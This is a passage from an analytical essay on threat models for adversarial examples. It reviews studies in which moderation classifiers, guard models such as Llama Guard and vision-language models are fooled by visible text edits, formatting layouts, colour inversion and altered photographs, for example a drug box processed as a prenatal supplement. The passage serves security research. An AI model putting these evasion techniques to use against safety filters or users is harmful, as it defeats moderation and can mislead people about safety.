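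Other reported attacks fit the same pattern. Vassilev and colleagues describe more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool the face checks of ID.me, an identity service that US states used for unemployment claims. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes. Prosecutors later accused a man of using wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service in a $2.5 million fraud. By contrast, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. In some, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals, and others were demonstrations by academics.

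*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects intruders in computer networks, still relies on the 2023 finding. It calls gradient attacks impractical there because outsiders can't inspect the model or query it freely, and many of its inputs depend on each other. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients can try random changes and keep the best, which is much the same strategy as a gradient attack. Gradient attacks can therefore reveal a weakness that real attackers would exploit by other means.

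### How official definitions are worded

NIST's guide mentions imperceptibility but does not require it. Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to any chosen class, "often with only minimal perturbation". They write elsewhere that such samples often remain "stealthy and imperceptible to humans". The word "often" allows obvious changes too. But they also describe adversarial examples as similar to an original sample, for instance by some measure of distance. This description fits altered photographs better than it fits the masks and wigs in their own list of real attacks.

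Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This is almost the definition that Gilmer and colleagues use. It does not require the attacker to start from an existing input, stay within a set distance of it or make changes that people can't perceive, so a spam message written from scratch would meet it.

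Article 15 also puts these attacks under cybersecurity, while its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act therefore treats what researchers call adversarial robustness mainly as a cybersecurity matter. Developers must choose measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which seems to require a threat model, but the article does not explain how to write one. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and hope that technical standards will connect the legal terms to the research. There is still time for that, because the article does not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in one of the Act's annexes and 2 August 2028 for those in another.

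### Results that cannot be compared

If every team writes its own threat model, their results may not be comparable. Suppose one team reports that attackers with €100 and ten attempts fool its fraud detector 5% of the time, and another reports 20% for attackers with €1,000 and unlimited attempts. The second detector may well be better. A leaderboard can rank 98 image models because they all face the same limit of 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues accept that such measurable rules have helped researchers build on each other's work.

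Researchers can use the same term for an attacker's knowledge and still assume different things. Apruzzese and colleagues found that in some papers a "white-box" attacker has access to the model's training data, while in others the attacker explicitly does not.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by testing several detectors against the same attackers at a range of budgets and publishing all the results. Suppose two fraud detectors perform as follows.

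| Attacker's budget | Detector A fooled | Detector B fooled |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | 2% | 10% |
| €200 | 15% | 18% |
| €2,000 | 90% | 30% |

A bank that mostly faces small-time fraudsters should choose A, and one that faces organised gangs should choose B. A single score would hide this. Results for different applications would still not be comparable, but nobody has to choose between a spam filter and a fraud detector, and a score at 8/255 can't be compared with a spam filter's results either.

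### Costs that are only guesses

The objection about costs is more serious. Dalvi and colleagues admit that each side can only roughly guess the other's costs and gains, and sometimes even its own. Kireev and colleagues reply that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. If a bank assumes that a new email address costs €5 when it really costs €20, it is preparing for a stronger attacker than the one it faces. A model that withstands every attack within a given budget at the assumed prices will also do so at the real, higher prices.

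The reply is correct, but assuming a strong attacker can reduce accuracy. When Kireev and colleagues trained payment models to resist attackers with a budget of $30, accuracy fell so far that ignoring the three changeable fields would have been better. Assuming too weak an attacker is also risky, since models trained against a budget of 10 gave large profits to attackers who could spend 1,000.

A lower bound also covers only the actions the defender has thought of. If the bank prices only changes to the card, the email provider and the device, it in effect assumes that any other action is impossible. A fraudster who bribes a shop to process the payment is outside the allowed set, however cautious the three prices are.

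In content moderation, an attacker's effort is often better measured in attempts, hours or banned accounts than in money. Gilmer and colleagues describe trolls who want to get something offensive onto a platform, and nobody knows how much that is worth to them. Researchers can still measure the effort needed to get one post through and use it to estimate how much harder a new classifier makes the attack, but they can't tell from this whether a determined troll will give up.

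Attacks also take less effort over time. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that computing an adversarial example is easy, and that the hard part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious signature. AI agents can now do much of that kind of programming, so a lower bound on the effort from 2022 may already be too high.

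## Does the attack depend on people not noticing?

The four views differ most on whether an altered input has to look unaltered. The small-change view includes this requirement, and Fazlija and colleagues keep it even without a norm. But Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of a real attacker who needs the change to go unnoticed. Three later studies of content moderation tested attacks with changes that anyone can see. Two others, both from 2026, describe attacks that can fail if the wrong person notices something odd.

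### Messages that only have to get through

Someone who sends abuse wants it to get past the filter and be understood. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that neither aim requires changes that readers will overlook. They think researchers lost sight of this by using altered sentences for several purposes at once. Such sentences can reveal security problems, but they can also show how a model copes with unusual inputs, help explain its decisions or serve as extra training data. Small, fluent changes are useful for training data, which should be of high quality, but a person sending abuse doesn't need them.

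They therefore put the attacker's goals in a new order.

| Goal | Measure | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the classifier | Attack success rate | First |
| Keep the harmful meaning | Human ratings of validity | First |
| Use little computation and few queries | Number of queries | First |
| Change little | Edit distance | Second |
| Write natural, grammatical text | Language-model score, grammar errors | Second |

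The lower-priority goals still have some value, since a fluent spam message or fake news story gets more of the response its author wants. The attacker sacrifices them only when they conflict with the higher-priority ones. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker learns only whether a message passed, because a real platform doesn't reveal its classifier's scores.

Many published attacks on text replaced words with synonyms, but these changes can be obvious to any reader and can also lose the original meaning. In one of the study's examples, such an attack changed "place" to "topographic" and "toaster" to "wassailer".

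To test attacks on tasks where real attackers exist, the researchers assembled Advbench, ten datasets covering misinformation in news, fake product reviews, toxic comments, spam, and sensitive information in company emails. They also wrote a simple attack, ROCKET, based partly on tricks they had seen in real messages on Chinese social media. It makes small edits to the spelling and spacing of words and adds unrelated words, which anyone could do by hand. Every attack targeted BERT, the language model that La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tested. BERT labelled between 92.1% and 99.7% of unaltered texts correctly. The table compares ROCKET with BERT-Attack, a published method that uses a language model to choose replacement words, and gives the average number of queries in brackets.

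| Texts | Average length | ROCKET | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets | 14 words | 72.4% (19) | 56.8% (139) |
| Sensitive emails | 22 words | 84.5% (21) | 90.3% (141) |
| Computer-written reviews | 67 words | 97.2% (37) | 94.6% (401) |
| Spam, SpamAssassin collection | 309 words | 1.1% (60) | 2.2% (4,336) |
| Spam, Enron collection | 312 words | 6.5% (57) | 1.4% (2,955) |
| Untrustworthy news | 499 words | 7.2% (300) | 7.0% (3,967) |
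| Satirical news | 647 words | 4.4% (324) | 30.6% (5,102) |

On short texts, the simple edits did about as well as the published method and needed far fewer queries. On spam and news, they mostly failed, as did nearly everything else the researchers tried. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the restriction to pass-or-reject answers and to distinctive features of these tasks. Text length may also contribute. A tweet may be abusive because of one or two words, which an edit can disguise, while a 300-word spam email contains many clues. These failures don't show that spam filters are safe, because a spammer can write a new message instead of editing an old one.

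The success rates also overstate how well BERT-Attack works. Three people rated the validity of altered texts from 0 (the harmful meaning is gone) to 2 (it is intact). On toxic comments, ROCKET averaged 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35, so most of BERT-Attack's successes there were useless to someone who wanted to send abuse. DeepWordBug, a published attack that edits characters, fooled the model on 85.4% of the abusive tweets, more than ROCKET did, but at that strength its validity score on toxic comments was only 1.03.

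By edit distance, the usual measure, ROCKET changed the abusive tweets by an average of 1,083 characters, compared with 22 for BERT-Attack, because it added far more text than the tweets contained. A test that limits the number of edits would exclude ROCKET, even though it left the abuse almost perfectly intact. Defences designed for subtle changes did not help much against it. One that replaces unusual words with common ones undid 85% of the successful changes that TextFooler, a synonym attack, made to these tweets, but only 13% of ROCKET's.

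All of this describes one classifier from 2018. The case for the reordered goals doesn't depend on it, but the success rates do.

### A message that readers have to notice

Modern moderation systems resist small edits better. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard text attacks on thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services and general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacks got at most 10% of harmful phrases past GPT-4o, but about 62% past the weakest system.

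They then tried a different attack, which places a harmful phrase inside a harmless review and uses layout and formatting to make the phrase stand out to a reader. The classifier mainly receives the text as a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, where the harmful words are scattered among praise for a hotel or a film.

This attack fails if people don't notice the phrase, so the researchers first tested which layouts made it easy to recognise. They devised 108 layouts and asked 120 people to compare them in pairs. A second group of 250 people then read samples of the 21 best layouts on their phones and typed out any harmful words they found. Ten layouts met the final threshold, with at least 80% of readers recognising the phrase, and the best reached 92%.

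With that layout and a single attempt, GPT-4o's detection rate for hateful phrases fell from 98.5% to 4.4%. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which had caught between 75% and 98% of the original phrases depending on the category, caught none. The highest detection rate in any category was 16.67%, for Microsoft's Azure service on sexual content. If readers recognise the phrase as well in the posts that pass as in those that are caught, about 77% of attempts in that category would both evade detection and be understood by a given reader.

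In their main result, Yang and colleagues report a detection rate below 1% with over 86% human recognition. They allow the attacker up to three attempts with different layouts and count a success if any of them passes. If the attempts were independent, a detection rate of 16.67% per attempt would fall to about 0.5% after three. A platform that suspended accounts after one flagged post would stop some of these attackers before they could try again.

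Part of the effect doesn't depend on appearance. Mixing the phrase into harmless text without visual emphasis got about 70% of samples past Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Adding visual emphasis raised this to 99%. The phrases in the main tests were also short, ten words or fewer. They came from a collection called AdvBench, which is different from Chen and colleagues' Advbench.

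The recognition rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday reading, because the paid participants knew they were looking for harmful content. Someone scrolling quickly through reviews might miss the hidden phrase, and this attack fails if the reader doesn't notice it. The participants weren't just guessing, though, since people who saw only harmless texts reported harm in about 3% of their judgements. The researchers also compared what participants typed with the hidden phrase, because some who claimed to have recognised all of it had found only a word or two.

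### Pictures that look obviously different

In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested seven simple, visible changes to images, including blur, random noise and colour changes. They sent about 600,000 queries to the image-moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, and didn't adapt the changes to any service. Three of the changes have no adjustable strength, and the table shows their effect on 1,000 pornographic images. The last three rows give the share of images that the service flagged at first but passed after the change.

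| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed without any change | 3.8% | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| Passed in greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Passed with colour channels swapped | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Passed with colours inverted | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |

Of the 912 images that OpenAI's service had flagged, 88 passed with no change (the first row) and 74 passed with their colours inverted. An uploader with a large collection could do about as well by posting everything unaltered and seeing what stays up. Inversion worked much better against Amazon's service, where it got 423 flagged images through, compared with 38 that passed unaltered.

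The other four transformations can be made stronger until they destroy the picture, so Alecci and colleagues set a minimum for each altered picture's computed similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. With a minimum of 0.6, scattered black and white dots got 45.5% of flagged images past Amazon's service and just over 30% past each of the other two. The researchers didn't ask people whether the altered pictures were still worth looking at. That probably matters to someone who sells pornography, though it may not to someone who posts it to shock strangers.

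These figures measure changed decisions rather than errors. An attack counts as successful if

f(x) = unsafe and f(x') = safe,

which is the prediction-change reading applied in one direction. Alecci and colleagues chose it because the labels in at least one of their collections contain mistakes and because each service applies its own rules. For the pornographic images this makes little difference, since nearly all the original flags were presumably right.

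It matters more for Hateful Memes, a collection whose harm may come from the picture and its words together. OpenAI's service flagged only 1,337 of the 11,605 memes, and its hate category doesn't cover pictures, so the service must have flagged these memes for other reasons. Inverting the colours changed 21.47% of those decisions, but some of the original flags may have been false alarms, and reversing a false alarm corrects a mistake. If 10 in every 100 flags were wrong and inversion changed 21 of the 100 decisions, between 11 and 21 of the changes let harmful content through. The result shows that the service's decisions are unstable, but not how many hateful memes an attacker could post.

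### Pictures that have to look ordinary

The people who see those pictures either want them or can't avoid them. In other attacks, the attacker needs to deceive the person looking at the picture.

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and answers in words. People increasingly treat its answers as authoritative, for example when they ask Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, whether a news photograph is genuine. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, describe an attack that exploits this trust. They altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would process it as a prenatal supplement. A user who sees the Roaccutane box and asks whether the drug is safe during pregnancy can get the answer for the supplement. Five of the six models tested called the drug safe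 every time, and only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it and gave a warning.

The attack works because the user and the model perceive different things in the same file. If the attacker posted an ordinary photograph of the supplement, the model's answer would be correct and nobody would take the wrong drug. If the attacker altered the photograph crudely, the user might become suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues therefore require two conditions for success:

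- **Behavioural goal:** the model's response advances the attacker's aim, such as spreading a false claim or promoting a poor product.
- **Observer constraint:** some outside observer cannot distinguish the conversation from a reference that the attacker has chosen, such as an ordinary exchange about medicine.

An observer here is a person or system, other than the attacked model, whose perception of the input matters to the attacker. The second condition applies to both the picture and the model's answer. When the researchers altered a photograph of worn-out shoes to resemble Nike Air Jordans, Grok recommended the worn-out shoes but named Air Jordans in its answer, which might have alerted a careful buyer.

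To find the limits of such attacks, they imagine an attacker who can show the model any picture while the user sees a different one. If the user asks who died today, even this attacker couldn't get a model with access to current news to name a living celebrity, because no picture makes that an honest answer. But an attacker who also controls the question could show readers a headline about a dead billionaire, show the model a portrait of Elon Musk, and ask who the person is. The model's correct answer would look like confirmation that Musk had died.

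The researchers had no inside access to the commercial models. They designed the alterations on publicly available models, using a technique about ten years old, and many of the alterations also worked on the commercial models.

| What the attacker wants the model to do | Altered pictures | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a photograph of a well-documented event fake | 8 | 6 | 37.5–100% |
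| Identify a celebrity as a particular other celebrity | 90 | 4 | 22–54% |
| Fail to identify the celebrity | 90 | 4 | 84–96% |
| Agree to turn an explicit picture into a cartoon | 100 | 3 | 70–100% |

Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 22% to 100% in their celebrity and explicit-picture tests. The rates were lowest for the hardest goal, which was to make the model give one particular wrong name. These rates are for the models of early 2026 and may not hold for the newer ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released.

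The rates also cover only the first condition, and it is somewhat doubtful that the attacks meet the second, that people don't notice the changes. Most of the tests let each colour value change by up to 8/255. With a limit of 4/255, attempts to make the model give a particular wrong name almost never succeeded. Pictures with prominent text, such as the drug box, needed a limit of 32/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are not fully imperceptible. In the experiment described earlier, which used a different attack, people who were looking for alterations flagged many of the altered pictures at only 16/255.

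The attack can still work if the change is visible. The user has no original to compare with the photograph and may mistake a slight texture for poor compression. The picture only has to look like a normal photograph of a drug box, so it is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues call a non-suspicious input than to an indistinguishable perturbation. Deceiving only some users may also be enough, since a false rumour can spread even if others see through it.

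As with the stop sign, it matters whether the attacker has an easier method. The altered photograph can fool a reader who puts the question to the chatbot directly, which a forged screenshot of the chatbot calling the moon landing fake can't do, although anyone can make one. Appearance therefore does seem to matter in this case, although the study demonstrates what attackers could do and doesn't show that any have done it.

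A machine could also notice the alteration. When shown an altered portrait next to the original, three of the commercial models identified the two as different people. But when the researchers asked which picture had been manipulated, the models picked the right one because of its visible noise. A platform might therefore catch some of these pictures by checking separately for manipulation, though it would rarely have the original for comparison.

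The last row of the table covers explicit pictures that the researchers altered to resemble toys. After the changes, two commercial detectors no longer flagged the pictures and image generators redrew them. The observer constraint is reversed here, because the attacker wants viewers to recognise the forbidden content and the model to miss it. The alterations were just as small as in most of the other tests, but they were kept small to preserve the explicit content rather than to hide anything from viewers. A small ε in an experiment is therefore no evidence that the attacker needs to go unnoticed.

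### False alarms from harmless pictures

An attacker may also want a filter to block something harmless. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with guard models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot or image editor. In their scenario, a competitor of an image-editing service posts altered photographs of pets and landscapes online. People download them, ask the service to remove the background or change a colour, and receive a message that their request breaks the rules. After enough refusals, they may stop trusting the service, or its operator may turn the guard model off.

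For a harmless picture x, the attacker looks for one change δ such that

G(x + δ, T) = unsafe for every realistic request T, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where G is the guard model's decision. The change has to work for every T because the attacker doesn't know what people will ask. Shi and colleagues found it by making the picture's internal representation in the guard model resemble those of many unsafe pictures at once. Copying a single unsafe picture worked less well.

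The researchers tested four guard models whose code and parameters are public, using everyday photographs and ten realistic requests for each. Before the changes, the models flagged at most 0.4% of these harmless requests. Afterwards, they flagged between 70% and 81% when the changes were limited to 8/255, and between 76% and 86% when the limit was 16/255. The attacker could also choose the reason for the flag. When the researchers aimed for "violent crimes", Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 80.6% of the requests for that reason.

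Shi and colleagues say that the changes must be imperceptible so that people keep sharing the pictures without detecting the tampering. Part of this requirement also follows from what counts as a false alarm. If the attacker added a visible scene of violence to the photograph, the guard model would be right to flag it. In the template's terms, o(x') has to remain "safe", so people must not see anything harmful in the picture. The attacker could still make a visible but harmless change, such as adding an odd decorative border, though people might be less willing to use the picture.

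No one has tested whether people would overlook these changes. Shi and colleagues rely on sample pictures and on LPIPS, the learned similarity measure described earlier, which gave average distances of 0.21 and 0.31 for the two limits. They call these scores low, but LPIPS can give low scores to pictures that look different to people.

A bigger obstacle for the attacker is that the method requires full knowledge of the guard model. Pictures designed for one of the four guard models fooled the others less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues point out that this poor transfer might suit a competitor, whose own guard model would be unaffected. But a service could avoid this version of the attack by keeping its guard model private, unless someone finds a version that transfers better. Ordinary image compression is a weak defence, since it lowered the success rate only from 78.4% to 71.2%.

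### Who sees the input and what they can do about it

The results are consistent once we specify who observes each attack. The table lists what that person has to perceive for the attack to work.

| Attack | Error the attacker wants | Observer | What the observer has to perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated boxing match | Miss | Paying viewer | The fight |
| Disguised abuse | Miss | Victim | The abuse |
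| Altered photograph of a drug | Wrong identification | Patient | An ordinary drug box |
| Harmless picture that a guard model blocks | False alarm | Innocent user | An ordinary picture |

Whether an attack must go unnoticed depends mostly on whether the observer is the attacker's ally or target. The paying viewer wants the stream to get through, while the patient would put the box down if the picture looked wrong. The victim of abuse is an exception, a target who must notice the attack for it to work. The two targets differ in what they can do once they notice. A suspicious patient can still decide not to take the drug, but a victim can report the post only after reading it, when the attacker already has what they wanted.

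Whether the attacker wants a miss or a false alarm matters less directly. An attacker who wants a miss usually has a payload to deliver, so visible changes are acceptable as long as they leave the payload intact. One who wants a false alarm often depends on an innocent person to submit the input, and that person mustn't become suspicious. Both patterns have exceptions. Someone who wears a disguise to get past a face scanner wants a miss, but may also have to fool a guard standing beside it. Someone who uploads thousands of harmless pictures from their own accounts to overwhelm a platform's reviewers with false alarms doesn't need to deceive any user about how the pictures look.

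Platforms also often send posts to a human moderator when the classifier is unsure, as the phishing detector did with web pages. If a strange layout only makes the classifier uncertain, the moderator sees the same phrase as everyone else and removes it. An attacker who uses visible changes therefore has to make the classifier confidently wrong, or hope that the platform has too few moderators. The success rates for visible attacks mostly leave out human review, so they measure how often the classifier fails rather than how often the whole moderation system does.

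A test therefore needs a separate requirement for each observer instead of a single limit on distance. Intended recipients must be able to recover the payload, and anyone who could stop the attack in time must find no reason to do so. Researchers have to test these requirements on people in different ways. Yang and colleagues' readers knew to look for harmful content, which makes a visible attack seem more effective than it would be among casual readers. Telling people to look for tampering makes a hidden attack seem less effective, because they find changes that an ordinary shopper or patient would miss. A study of a pirate stream should tell participants what they are watching, because the stream's customers know, while a study of the altered drug box should let participants believe that it is an ordinary photograph.

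## Can people agree that the meaning survived?

Synonym attacks often rely on software to check that an altered text keeps its meaning. When researchers showed the altered texts to people, they found that many of the texts no longer had the same meaning. One attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This counted as a successful attack because the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative.

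In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues tested two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on collections of reviews. For each attack and collection, ten people rated each of 100 successful examples on whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below 4 (agree). Earlier studies had asked how similar the original and altered texts were, but people tend to call sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. A grammar checker also found new errors in 38% of the altered texts.

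The judges agreed only loosely. On average, about five of the ten chose the same answer on a five-point scale. This understates their agreement, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different answers, but one person's rating of one sentence is still weak evidence.

### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger survey, with 378 adults and nine attacks that replace words. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, and said whether each was positive or negative, whether its grammar was correct, how clear it was, and whether a computer had altered it. Participants later saw four more altered reviews beside the originals and rated whether the meaning had survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).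 The table shows five of the nine attacks.

| Reviews | Given the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |

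Participants gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original one. But they also disagreed with the official label of 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. The results vary widely between attacks. For reviews altered with BAE, participants chose the original label about as often as they would have by guessing between positive and negative, so they learned almost nothing about what the original reviewer thought.

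TextFooler's changes preserved the label almost as often as leaving the text unaltered did, but they scored only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. Both can be true because changing a review's praise from the dialogue to the costumes alters its meaning but leaves it favourable. Conversely, Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes modern English from Shakespeare's, for which changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

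The right question to ask people about an altered text depends on what the tested system is for. They should judge whether the whole meaning survived if the system translates, but only whether the text is still abusive if it is a moderation classifier.

### Why the share of valid examples varies so much

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report a far worse figure in *Adversarial GLUE*. They applied 14 attack methods to five standard language tasks to build a shared robustness test. About 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, and about 10% got the original label from at least four of five annotators.

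The voting rule explains part of the difference. If each annotator independently gave the original label 72% of the time, as in Dyrmishi's survey, at least four of five would do so for about 57% of the texts. Selection may explain some of the rest. Wang and colleagues kept only examples that fooled several models. This removes examples that fooled one model by chance, but it also favours texts whose meaning changed, because a good model should change its answer to those. Some of the tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, are also harder than telling praise from complaint.

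In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) found a much higher share of valid examples for abusive text. They ran 25 variants of six attacks on toxic comments and tweets, which produced 936,742 altered texts. They then used software to filter for texts that were still toxic, had few grammatical errors and read as if a person had written them. Annotators checked 200 random texts after each filtering step.

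| Step | Texts left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Remove duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Remove bad grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Remove unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Remove non-toxic text | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

They kept 28% of the texts, but the other 72% weren't necessarily invalid. About half were duplicates, and people judged 88.5% of the first sample toxic. The last step seems to have removed mostly toxic texts. Going by the samples, about 353,000 texts were toxic before it and 249,000 after it, so around 104,000 of the 137,000 discarded texts were toxic. This estimate is rough because it relies on samples of 200, but it is plausible because the filter kept a text only if two models both classified it as toxic, and one of them, a Mistral language model, was right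 just 76% of the time. The Mistral model's prompt referred to "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", while the human annotators' definition included propaganda and sexually explicit material.

Three annotators judged each text, and a fourth person decided when they disagreed. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the three disagreed or give any other measure of agreement, so it is unclear how many texts were borderline.

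### Indirect abuse and altered pictures

Abuse is harder to judge when it is only implied. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Chinese replies that insult people indirectly. They then disguised the wording with similar-sounding characters, reordered characters, traditional characters or emoji. Three annotators with backgrounds in Chinese linguistics rated samples from 1 to 5. The disguised texts averaged 3.97 for harmfulness, and disguising them lowered their naturalness from 4.20 to 3.59. Agreement was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 for harmfulness and 0.81 for naturalness. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

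However, three specialists may recognise a disguise that ordinary readers miss. They also read each reply together with the comment it answered, while the detectors received only the reply. In one example, someone asks whether female graduates face discrimination, and the reply is that employers just pick the prettiest one. Without the question, this could be a complaint about a hiring practice. In one disguised version, a similar-sounding character turns the word for "female" into a surname, and some readers may not work out the original word.

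Researchers can ask people what an altered picture shows or whether someone has tampered with it. Fazlija and colleagues asked only about tampering, although their definition also requires the picture to keep its label. Their 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Across the six attacks, real pictures averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, and altered ones between −1.69 and −0.52. For every attack, the two averages differed by at least 1.1 points, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.2. These ratings don't measure whether people would still give the altered pictures their original labels. They might not for ACA, an attack that draws a new picture only vaguely resembling the original.

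The ratings of real pictures also depended on what else people saw. The two lowest averages, 0.59 and 0.72, came from participants who saw real pictures mixed with the output of two of the more convincing attacks. A study that shows people only altered inputs cannot detect this shift.

### Software as the judge

Fazlija and colleagues estimate that testing one attack on people costs about £215. People can't judge every sentence in an attack that tries thousands of candidates, so such an attack needs an automatic check that the meaning survived.

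The most common check uses a model that computes one embedding for a whole text. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. The attack accepts a candidate if the similarity is above a threshold, often around 0.85 or lower.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this check on news texts. When they replaced up to ten words with random common words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Replacing words with their opposites gave about the same similarity as replacing them with synonyms. The check requires these models to distinguish texts that share nearly all their words, which they mostly aren't trained to do.

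A dictionary is not a reliable check either. The PWWS attack takes its replacements from WordNet, which lists synonyms for each sense of a word, but the attack ignores which sense applies. It can turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee found that, of the 26,600 substitutions PWWS made in their sample, only about 20% used a synonym in the right sense. Matching the sense is a stricter standard than many tests need, since three-quarters of the PWWS reviews in Dyrmishi's survey kept their label.

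Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. If the model gives the words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A text has a perplexity of 20 if a language model gives every word in it a probability of 1/20. Low perplexity suggests fluent writing, but a fluent sentence can say the opposite of the original. In a study of attacks on meaning checks, Morris used a related test that rejected any replacement far less likely than the original word. Changing "please those who love movies" to "displease those who hate movies" passed that test, and the full altered sentence had a similarity of 0.92 to the original. A perplexity limit can also reject valid examples, because language models give low probability to slang and deliberate misspellings that readers understand easily.

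A general-purpose model can judge validity directly, but its accuracy depends on the attack. When Fazlija and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, it recognised 95% of the pictures altered by one attack but only 29% of those altered by another, called AdvPP. People also found AdvPP's pictures the hardest to spot, but on average they still rated them as modified. Standard measures of image quality did worse, and the attack that people noticed most easily ranked first in their combined ranking. GPT-4o is an older model, and current ones may do better.

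Any automatic judge becomes less reliable when an attack searches for sentences that the judge will accept. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of sentences whose meaning has changed. If an attack tries 50 such sentences and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Changing the meaning also makes it easier to change the classifier's answer, so the attack tends to find sentences that the judge wrongly accepted.

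Kang and colleagues saw an extreme case of a related problem. When they trained their model only to get replies past a detector, people judged 9.6% of its replies toxic. When they also rewarded it for keeping the harmful intent and writing naturally, the share rose to 77.5%. They sensibly used separate judges for training and the final evaluation.

### Fitting the checks to human judgement

Morris and colleagues tried to improve the automatic checks by choosing thresholds that matched people's ratings. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum similarity between two words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. They then generated examples with minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99, and had ten people rate each of 100 examples at every level. At 0.98, people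 agreed on average that the meaning had survived. They also rejected any change that made the grammar checker report a new error.

With these checks, TextFooler's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, from 85–95% to 5–15%. Most of the drop came from the word threshold. Removing that threshold raised the success rate to 53–87%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it by less than two points.

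A strict threshold also rejects good synonyms that happen to score 0.85, and the attack may then find no other way to fool the classifier. The low rates therefore don't show that over 70% of the original successes were invalid. They measure only what this attack can do under these checks, and a person using a thesaurus could do more.

Some of the remaining successes were also doubtful. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each grammatical news text, the grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors. Different forms of the same verb also have very similar embeddings, so the stricter attack could pass both checks by using wrong verb forms, and Chiang and Lee found that it often did. Readers can usually still understand such sentences, so the errors may be harmless in a test of disguised abuse, but they matter if the altered text has to look professional, as a phishing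 email does.

The choice of checks can change which attack looks better. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, but it also used looser checks. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods with the same checks, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% with strict checks, and 95.0% against 91.1% with loose ones).

### What an 80% success rate is worth

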